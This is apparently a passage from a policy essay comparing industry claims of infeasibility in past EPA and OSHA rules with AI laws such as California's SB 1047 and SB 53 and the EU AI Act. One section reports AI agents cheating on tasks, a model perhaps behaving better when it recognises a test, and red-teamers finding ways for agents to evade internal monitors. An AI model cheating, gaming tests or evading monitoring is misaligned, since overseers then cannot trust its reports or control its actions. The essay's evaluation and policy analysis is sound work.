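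The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (11 April 1973) gave the carmakers the extra year they had asked for, but imposed interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with lower limits in California. Ford had offered to meet limits of 1.6 and 19. About 85% of the 1975 models had catalytic converters. Honda had meanwhile developed an engine that met the original 1975 limits without one. After further delays, the limits that Congress had written for 1975 took full effect only in the 1980 and 1981 models. The carmakers were right that they needed more time, though they got the extra years partly through successful lobbying.

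### From 500 parts per million to one

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In October 1974 OSHA cut the limit on workers' average exposure over a shift from 500 parts per million to one. According to ELR's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975), a legal summary, the gas had caused cancer in rats at 50 parts per million, and 13 workers had recently died of a rare liver cancer.

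The industry said OSHA's vinyl chloride limit was infeasible, and the agency's own technical consultant agreed. Manufacturers including Goodrich, Union Carbide and Firestone challenged the limit in the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost in 1975. ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* noted that the judges stressed the danger to workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

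*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the industry had complied fully within 18 months. The consultant had estimated the cost at about $1 billion, but companies spent between $228 million and $278 million. They mostly took expected steps, sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating some of the work. But within a year of the rule, an unforeseen process for stripping leftover gas from the plastic had also come onto the market. Goodrich, which had sued to stop the rule, licensed the process to other manufacturers.

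The companies may have been sincere in 1974, since a company can be unable to do something one year and find out how the next. When a company honestly says it doesn't know how to comply, that is good evidence of what it knows now, but much weaker evidence of what its engineers will achieve once they have to try.

The same report compared the forecasts for seven other OSHA rules with what happened. OSHA had expected the cotton dust limits to cost the textile industry $280 million a year, but they actually cost about $83 million. Foreign competition was already pushing mills to buy modern machines, which were faster and less dusty. The share of workers with serious breathing disease caused by the dust fell from 20% to about 1%. Metal foundries met a limit on formaldehyde for about half the expected cost, mostly by changing their resin instead of adding ventilation. Grain companies had predicted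 that a rule on explosive dust would force many sites to close, but few if any closed.

OSHA's own contractor also overestimated. It put the cost of dust controls in textile mills at $1.1 billion, while the industry estimated $543 million, though for slightly looser limits. OSHA used the industry's figure and said that even this was probably too high.

### Smelters and power presses

OSHA's 1978 rule on lead had a very different result. It cut the permitted level in air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Most people involved agreed that smelters that recycle old car batteries could get down to about 100 with ordinary equipment. OSHA counted on rebuilt plants and new ways of smelting to reach 50, and gave these smelters five years.

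The new methods never became established. The one American recycler that used the most promising process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most of the plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200. Companies relied on respirators and better hygiene, which gave workers some protection but did not clean the air as the rule required.

OSHA had estimated that complying with this rule would require an investment of about $150 million in 1992 prices. The industry had spent no more than $20 million, mainly because it had not done the work the rule required. Anyone who compares only the predicted and actual costs would count this failure as another case of exaggerated fears.

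A 1988 rule on power presses, machines that stamp metal, is relevant to AI because it failed for lack of a certifier. OSHA allowed factories to use an electronic sensor that starts the press when the worker's hands are clear. European factories had used such sensors successfully, and OSHA expected savings of about $182 million a year. But it required an independent organisation to certify each system, and none would do so because the fees were too small to justify the risk of ruinous lawsuits after a single accident. Six years later, hardly any American factory used the sensors.

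### Electric cars and fuel from grass

In 1990, months after General Motors showed a prototype electric car, California required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers offered in the state have no exhaust emissions by 1998, rising to 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. The companies replied that batteries were too heavy and expensive to give drivers the range they wanted. A panel of experts advising the state reported in 1995 that better batteries would not be ready in time, and the next year the state dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. It later let companies meet most of the 2003 quota with other kinds of clean car. General Motors leased out about 1,100 electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them.

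Carmakers were largely right about the timetable. Electric cars, counting plug-in hybrids, did not reach a tenth of new car sales in California until 2021, 18 years after the original date. General Motors' prototype proved that engineers could build an electric car, but the quota also required roughly 100,000 people a year to buy one. Supporters credit the quota with keeping carmakers at work on batteries and hybrids in the intervening years, which may be true.

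Congress took a bigger risk in 2007, when it required refiners to use cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from grass, wood and crop waste that no commercial plant was yet producing. The quota was 100 million gallons for 2010, 500 million for 2012 and 16 billion for 2022. If the EPA forecast that supply would fall short of a year's quota, it had to lower the quota to match the forecast. It lowered the quotas for 2010 and 2011 to several million gallons each, but refiners still had no fuel to buy. When it set the 2012 quota at almost nine million gallons, the refiners' trade association sued.

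In *API v. EPA* (2013), the court that had decided the carmakers' case struck down the 2012 figure. The EPA had deliberately made its forecast more optimistic to encourage the new industry, but the law called for a neutral one. The judges also distinguished this case from earlier technology-forcing rules, in which the companies under pressure could improve the technology themselves, whereas refiners only bought the fuel. They paraphrased the EPA's message to the producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." California's condition on nuclear waste had the same flaw, because it left power companies waiting for the federal government.

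For 2022, the EPA cut the quota from 16 billion gallons to 630 million, about 4% of the original. Most of that was gas from landfills and similar sources, which regulators had decided to count toward the quota.

### Twenty-eight forecasts

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies exaggerate. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), a campaign that collected failed predictions by business, summarised the Office of Technology Assessment's review by saying that rules had proved "far, far cheaper" than opponents predicted. It named vinyl chloride and cotton dust as examples but did not mention the lead smelters. The Office itself had chosen mostly controversial rules to review, some because researchers had already published studies of them.

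A more basic bias is that regulators often abandon rules they believe are infeasible. OSHA never imposed the union's cotton dust limit of 100 micrograms, so nobody knows whether the mills could have met it. Researchers can mostly study only rules that regulators already had reason to think achievable, which makes industry's warnings look less reliable than they may be. But some of the abandoned rules might have succeeded, and nobody knows how many.

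In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared cost forecasts with later studies for a broader sample of 28 rules, most of them American. The total cost was lower than forecast for 14 rules and higher for only three. The evidence of overestimation was weaker for the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed. Those forecasts were often accurate, and for ordinary EPA and OSHA rules they were too low about as often as too high. They were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

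The totals were too high largely because the rules achieved less than planned. Suppose that a regulator expects 100 factories to install a filter for $1 million each, and only 60 do so:

forecast = 100 × $1 million = $100 million

actual cost = 60 × $1 million = $60 million

The total is 40% below the forecast, although the filter cost exactly what the regulator expected. The benefits are lower than promised too.

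Most of these forecasts came from government agencies, so the study does not measure how far companies exaggerate. It also covers cost rather than technical possibility. But the study is a good reason to doubt that rules always turn out easier than expected.

### Why some predictions failed

The table compares five of the rules.

| Rule | What already worked | Who else could supply a solution | Time allowed | Result |
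|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Ways to seal leaks and ventilate plants | Rivals that could license a better process | A few months, with respirators in the meantime | Full compliance within 18 months |
| Car exhausts, 1970 | Almost nothing at first; one test car in 500 by 1972 | Catalyst makers and Honda | About four years | Converters in 1975, full limits five to six years late |
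| Lead in battery recycling, 1978 | Equipment good enough for about 100 micrograms, not 50 | One promising smelting process | Five years | Most plants above even the old limit in 1994 |
| Electric cars, 1990 | A prototype with a short range | Battery makers, who were not ready | Eight years to the first quota | Early quotas dropped, 10% of sales 18 years late |
| Cellulosic biofuel, 2007 | Small trial plants | Fuel producers, who missed their own forecasts | Three years to the first quota | About 4% of the original 2022 quota |

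The best evidence that a rule is feasible is a working example that does what the rule requires. The prototype electric car did not, because meeting the quota depended on price and range as well as exhaust. The single successful test car of 1972 did so only partly, because it had not run for 50,000 miles.

A claim that a rule cannot be met is also easier to test when someone other than the regulated company would profit from showing that it can. Catalyst makers had a reason to tell the EPA what their products could do, and Goodrich could earn money from a process that its rivals needed. But a supplier's claims are weaker evidence than a working product. The EPA's biofuel forecasts drew on the plans of producers who needed investors, and those plans were much too optimistic.

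Extra time did not always lead to success. The vinyl chloride industry had the least time and succeeded, while the smelters had five years and failed. A later deadline helps when engineers have a promising method to improve, but it may only postpone the failure when they have none.

All five rules set a target that inspectors could measure, such as gas in the air or gallons sold. This let people check afterwards whether the industry had been right to call the targets unachievable. A rule that required AI models to be "safe" would not allow that check, because it would not set a measurable target.

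### Putting an AI developer's claim to the test

Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's results ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If xAI told a regulator that nobody could get cheating in these scenarios below 50%, the regulator could point to three competitors that had done so. Google could not blame Flash's result on a lack of knowledge, because Neon did much better, although the same methods might not work on Flash, the cheaper model.

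These figures are good evidence of what is feasible on that test, but not of whether a low-scoring model is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra may lead partly because it recognises tests and behaves better in them. A regulator should check the scores against how models behave in real use before using them in a rule. It should also change the scenarios regularly, or developers will train their models to pass them.

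Outsiders can run such a test on a product that anyone can buy, but many claims concern what happens inside a company. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, on how OpenAI monitors the AI agents its staff use. Two researchers with deep access to the system had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning training runs when they started. The company has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. OpenAI could evidently do more than it had been, and the public would probably not have learned this without the researchers' access. Apollo Research, by contrast, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was too little time to reach firm conclusions.

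The most useful evidence for judging a claim that a rule cannot be met would be the company's record of what it had tried, including safety methods that worked but cost too much or made the model less capable. This record would help an evaluator tell whether the company was unable to meet the rule or unwilling to. Besides time with the finished model, the evaluator would need versions without safeguards, permission to train them further, and staff who could speak freely.

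The EPA's experience in 1972 suggests that regulators should set rules for the evidence companies submit. The carmakers often sent in results without properly describing the car or the purpose of the test. They rarely repeated a test, even when the result was odd, and seldom explained the adjustments they had made. An AI regulator could require developers to report every test in a standard form, including failures. It would also need the power to demand evidence from competitors, suppliers and testing companies, as the EPA did, because otherwise it would see only what the developer chose to share.

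Developers' statements are hard to interpret because their interests conflict. A company that wants to avoid a rule has a reason to say that compliance is impossible, but it also tells customers and investors that its product is reliable. A company that is ahead on safety may exaggerate how easy a rule is to meet, because the rule would hurt its rivals more. A regulator can compare what a company says to different audiences and give more weight to statements that go against the company's interest. Competitors are also a useful check, unless they all benefit from saying the same thing, as the Justice Department alleged of the carmakers in 1969.

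Independent evaluators have interests of their own. A testing company may depend on the developer for access and future work, or may find more dangers because it sells protection against them. Liability is another problem, as the power-press rule suggests. If evaluators could be liable for a catastrophe caused by a model they had approved, few would accept the job, and they might be unable to get insurance for it. A law requiring outside approval would have to limit the liability of evaluators who made honest mistakes, or give the work to a public body like the UK AI Security Institute.

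Proofs by Anthropic and Theorem have weakened one claim of infeasibility, that formal verification is too expensive for ordinary software. But no supplier or rival can yet guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help anyone make a pathogen. Demanding that guarantee is more like the biofuel quota than the vinyl chloride limit, because nobody has a working method that a deadline could make companies adopt or improve.

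A regulator could still forbid the release of models that do not meet such a demand, and the danger might justify doing so. But it could not rely on the vinyl chloride case to predict that developers would comply within 18 months, so it would have to defend the rule as a ban that might last many years.

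## How feasibility arguments have changed AI laws

Legislators in California, Brussels and Beijing have all softened AI rules after critics said that nobody could comply with them. The successive drafts are public, so readers can check what each deleted phrase would have required. Some phrases demanded something that no developer could do, but in several cases legislators also dropped duties that developers could have met at some expense.

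### A promise about an untrained model

The 20 March 2024 version of California's Senate Bill 1047 required developers to decide, before training a large model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone use a weapon to cause mass casualties. They also had to leave a margin for safety, allow for abilities that outside experts might add through further training, and certify the result under penalty of perjury.

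In April, CalChamber (2024) called the certainty this required "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Ball (2024), a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objected in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* that it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will use a general-purpose tool for harm.

The objection was strong, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But a developer needed the safety determination only to claim an exemption, not to train a model. Without the exemption, it had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and hold off only if an unreasonable risk remained. After training, it could test the model and claim the determination then. An honest mistake was not a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until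 it complied.

In a later April text, the California Legislature (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", a more accurate name. By June, it had also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance".

CalChamber still saw a catch-22. It argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had shown that it qualified for the exemption. The second claim was wrong, because developers could train a model without the exemption. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the argument with approval, and the committee removed the exemption. Opponents' complaints about an exemption they could not use had helped to produce a bill that required every developer of a covered model to assess its risks.

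The committee found another feasibility problem, in the rules on retrained models. The original developer stayed responsible for a version that someone else had trained further, unless that training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ to train, so for the smallest of them the limit was:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 30% of the original training

Much less training than this can change a model. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 learned from 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI had told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens:

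200,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 = about 1 part in 65 million

The committee doubted that a developer could be responsible for everything in between, but its amendment only let officials adjust the limit from 2027. In August legislators added a limit of $10 million, above which whoever retrained the model became responsible for it. That was still far more than the cost of removing safeguards. Brookings notes that people could strip them from the leading downloadable models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

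The June amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. The earlier version required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might only require them to try, so it replaced the wording with a plain prohibition. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an independent auditor before releasing a model.

### Assurance without certainty

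Critics kept attacking the guarantee. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of their model, "an impossible task", and could face perjury charges if they failed. The trade association quoted an example from Ball in which a hacker with poor English asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email from the IT director of a wastewater plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code himself and uses the email to steal passwords, a purpose the chatbot's developer could not have known.

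By then the bill required only reasonable assurance, and Brookings listed the claim that developers must prove every use safe as one of four common misrepresentations of it. Brookings also thought critics were wrong about perjury. In California, perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so a mistaken forecast about a model would not qualify. Brookings concluded that the false claim about proof probably helped to get "reasonable assurance" removed from the bill.

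Brookings is right about the June text, but its criticism is less fair to people who wrote in April. Reasonably "excluding the possibility" of a hazardous capability is closer to a guarantee than providing reasonable assurance is. Brookings also concedes that the shutdown rule was ambiguous. The June version limited the duty to modified versions and copies "controlled by a developer", but it also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. Publishers of downloadable models could have read this as requiring them to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. In August, legislators added that limit to the mention of "a covered model".

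The critics' best answer is that even a standard that falls short of certainty needs some way to tell who has met it. Zoe Lofgren had pointed out that the standardised tests the bill relied on did not exist. In a second letter, sent after the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats added that AI safety researchers disagreed even about definitions. When American nuclear regulators ask for reasonable assurance, they can refer to detailed regulations on pumps, pipes and emergency power, but a Californian court would have had nothing comparable for AI.

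This is a serious objection, but it shows that compliance would have been hard to judge, not that complying would have been impossible. A developer could have run every test known to specialists and still not known whether a judge would consider that enough.

### Reasonable care and the veto

In July Anthropic (2024) made a more careful version of the argument that didn't claim the duty was impossible. It said that enforcing "reasonable assurance" before any harm had occurred might suit a mature industry, but that good practice in AI safety was still a matter of original research. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and applying it to a first product still revealed many ambiguities. Training could also take months, so describing every later test in detail before training began was impractical. Officials might be wrong about which precautions worked.

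Anthropic wanted developers to write and publish their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies that had no plan, did not follow the one they had or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a poor plan would count against the developer in court. But Anthropic rejected the comparison between a model and an ordinary tool. It wrote that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product, whereas a developer can in principle train a model to refuse.

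The bill's author accepted many of these proposals. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to Calvin, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The sponsors thus accepted the critics' factual point. Developers would record their tests before release instead of listing them before training. The amendments also removed the perjury clause and allowed the state to seek fines only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent.

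The new standard also partly solved the problem of having no measure to judge developers by. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models. A court can make this comparison without a science of AI safety. The comparison works less well if the whole industry is careless, though the bill did not make it conclusive.

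The final text also dealt with most of Ball's example, since a polite email would probably not qualify under its definition. It counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure only if the attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and only if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

The amended bill still forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version, but developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain. A joint letter published by NetChoice still quoted eight members of Congress who thought it difficult or impossible to "certify certain outcomes". That objection no longer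 applied, because the amended bill imposed a duty of care, which concerns developers' conduct rather than outcomes.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Claims that developers could not comply had changed the bill's wording, but nothing in his message suggests that they caused the veto. Industry lobbying may have influenced him in ways the message does not reveal.

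### Keeping one's own promises

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Their recommendations led to Senate Bill 53, which he signed that September. The law sets no standard of assurance or care and does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

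In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi joked that a company could have met the earlier bill's definition of a safety protocol by writing that it laughed at safety and would keep laughing. The bill's separate duty of reasonable care would have made such a protocol unlawful. SB 53 has no equivalent duty. It requires a company to address a list of topics, including how it sets danger thresholds and uses outside testers, but the company can choose very lax answers.

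Legislators weakened SB 53 further as it moved through the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes amendments requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns. The July version would also have required developers to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The September version only requires them to summarise their risk assessments, the results and the other steps they took under their framework.

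Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing power could have brought a fine of up to $10 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down any model they still controlled. In place of this, SB 53 requires them only to describe to the state their plans for serious incidents, even for models they cannot shut down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said it had considered the lessons of the earlier bill.

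Companies could have met every demand that these cuts removed. They already hire outside auditors for their accounts and outside testers for their models. An auditor can also check whether a company follows its own plan without knowing how safe the model is.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments they passed in 2026 removed the ban. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

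New York's ban, like SB 1047's, was demanding but possible to obey, because a developer can always choose not to release a model. A developer might not have known in advance what a court would call unreasonable, but a reasonable care standard carries the same uncertainty.

In 2024 Anthropic asked California to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, arguing that a short deadline would distract people dealing with an emergency. California adopted 15 days in SB 53, but New York kept 72 hours. New York's rule is a small test of the feasibility claim, because the shorter deadline will look more reasonable if companies manage to file useful reports within it.

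Illinois has revived the audit requirement that California considered and then abandoned, with a start date two years earlier. Its Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The main danger is that nobody will accept the risk of conducting the audits, just as the American rule on power presses failed because nobody would accept the risk of certifying the equipment.

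### Data without errors

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The rules would have required the data used to train and test these systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Trade associations such as DigitalEurope objected that this was unrealistic.

They were right. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, such as a photograph of one animal labelled as another. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. In a set of a million examples with that error rate, even reviewers who caught 99% of the mistakes would leave hundreds:

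1,000,000 × 3.3% × 1% = 330 errors

The final AI Act of 2024 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. A company that never checked its labels would still have trouble arguing that it had done its best.

Legislators relaxed a similar demand about human supervisors. The proposal required the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, which nobody can do with a large neural network. The final text requires them to be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

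The phrase "technically feasible" qualifies three of the Act's duties. Under Article 9, companies must eliminate or reduce the risks of high-risk systems through design as far as this is technically feasible. The proposal's wording was "as far as possible". Read literally, the new wording may be stricter, because a precaution can be technically feasible and very expensive. The article also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a company that has done everything feasible does not comply if its product is still dangerous. American cotton mills, by contrast, could lawfully expose workers to whatever risk remained after feasible precautions.

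Article 14 requires companies to build human oversight measures into a high-risk system when that is technically feasible. Otherwise, or in addition, they can specify measures for the customer to take. The original proposal already included this wording.

Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that a computer can recognise them as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. Someone can remove a hidden mark from a short text by rewriting it, so companies could not have met an absolute duty. The 2021 proposal contained no duty to add machine-readable marks, so the feasibility clause accompanied a new obligation instead of weakening an old one.

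The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify how safe a model must be. Developers that sign a code of practice published in July 2025 also promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they largely write the criteria for that judgement themselves.

### Waiting for the standards

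The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into methods and tests. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the documents by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

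In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, or on a fixed final date if they were not. The European Parliament and the member states preferred to set only fixed dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

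Compliance without standards was harder but not impossible, because the standards are voluntary and a company can show in another way that it meets the law. But the company would have had to guess what a regulator would accept, and might have rebuilt its product once the standards appeared. Officials would also have struggled to judge compliance. The delay is therefore a reasonable response to the difficulty of proving compliance.

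The Omnibus delay was more generous than the extra year that American carmakers won in 1973, which they had to justify and which came with interim limits. The Omnibus postponed the duties for every company, including those that were ready, without setting any interim requirements. Its fixed dates do have one advantage over the Commission's plan. Company employees help write the standards, and under that plan, slow work on the standards could have delayed their employers' obligations.

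### True and accurate

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after the release of ChatGPT. They required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate" and companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. If a system produced forbidden content, its provider had three months to retrain the model so that it would not do so again.

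Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought chatbots might be unable to meet the accuracy rule. Some readers took the rule for a ban on language models, and read literally it nearly was one, because every such model sometimes invents facts. The rule also made no sense for fiction, which is not meant to be factually accurate.

The final rules appeared on 13 July. Providers must now take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy of their training data and, in ways that suit the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. If they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report the matter, but the final rules drop the three-month deadline. They also exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the Chinese public.

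The regulator removed the demand that no chatbot could meet, but kept its political demands and its control over what chatbots say. Content must still reflect "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion still need a security assessment.

A technical document issued in February 2024 gave companies a measurable target. They must test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Officials can repeat the test, but passing it shows little about whether a model's answers are true, because most of the test concerns forbidden political content, discrimination and similar matters.

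### A wrong date of birth

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and people can have false data about themselves corrected. The regulation has no special exception for language models.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint with the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without blocking all other information about the person. In a privacy version of Russell's conditional rule, noyb replied that if a system cannot produce accurate data about people, companies may not use it for that purpose.

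OpenAI's privacy policy similarly states that the company may be unable to correct an error because of the way its models work, but that people can ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output. An engineer cannot simply find and edit a person's birthday in a language model, because the model's knowledge is spread across its parameters. Further training may change one answer, but the error may reappear when a user words the question differently.

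In 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to let people correct false information or, if correction was technically impossible, have it erased. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and maintained that correction was not yet possible. European regulators took a harder line in May 2024, when their joint task force on ChatGPT wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to excuse a breach of the GDPR. The task force's report was preliminary and did not decide any case.

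The Austrian authority passed noyb's complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish regulator said in March 2025 that it was still handling the case, and it does not appear to have issued a decision since. That month noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. OpenAI said that the version involved had since gained the ability to search the web, which improved its accuracy.

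OpenAI can comply crudely by blocking names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of the law professor and the Australian mayor it had falsely linked to scandals. A block like this stops the false claim, but it also stops true statements about that person and anyone else with the same name. Correcting one fact inside the model may be technically infeasible, but OpenAI can keep the false claim out of its product if it accepts a less useful product.

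### What legislators removed

The table classifies the main changes by the kind of demand that they removed.

| Rule | Earlier wording | Later wording | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, exemption | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability before training | No exemption, but a risk assessment before release | An impossible demand for new frontier models, though an optional one |
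| SB 1047, standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | A demanding duty with no agreed test |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | No release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it | A demanding but possible duty |
| SB 53, audits | Every year from 2030 | None | A possible duty, if enough auditors existed |
| RAISE Act | No deployment at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and report incidents | A demanding but possible duty |
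| EU AI Act, data | Free of errors and complete | The same, to the best extent possible | An impossible demand for large data sets |
| EU AI Act, oversight | Fully understand the system | Properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations | An impossible demand for large neural networks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From August 2026 or 2027 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing permanently; the duties were possible but hard to demonstrate |
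| China, output | True and accurate | Effective measures to improve accuracy | An impossible demand for chatbots |
| GDPR | Accurate personal data | Unchanged | Nothing so far |

Most of these changes replaced a required result with a required effort. The impossible demands all covered an unlimited range of cases, such as every label in a data set or every answer from a chatbot. Requiring effort avoids that problem, but it also gives developers less reason to outdo their competitors. Legislators could instead have required a lower, measurable result, as Chinese officials did with their 90% pass mark, but California and New York set no such figure.

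The American changes also went well beyond what infeasibility could justify. By June 2024, legislators had removed the demand for a safety promise about an untrained model. The release bans and the Californian audits disappeared later, although developers could have complied with both. Newsom and Hochul gave other reasons for their decisions, so it is unclear how much the claims of infeasibility contributed. Those claims may have made a strict law look unreasonable even after the demand about untrained models was gone.
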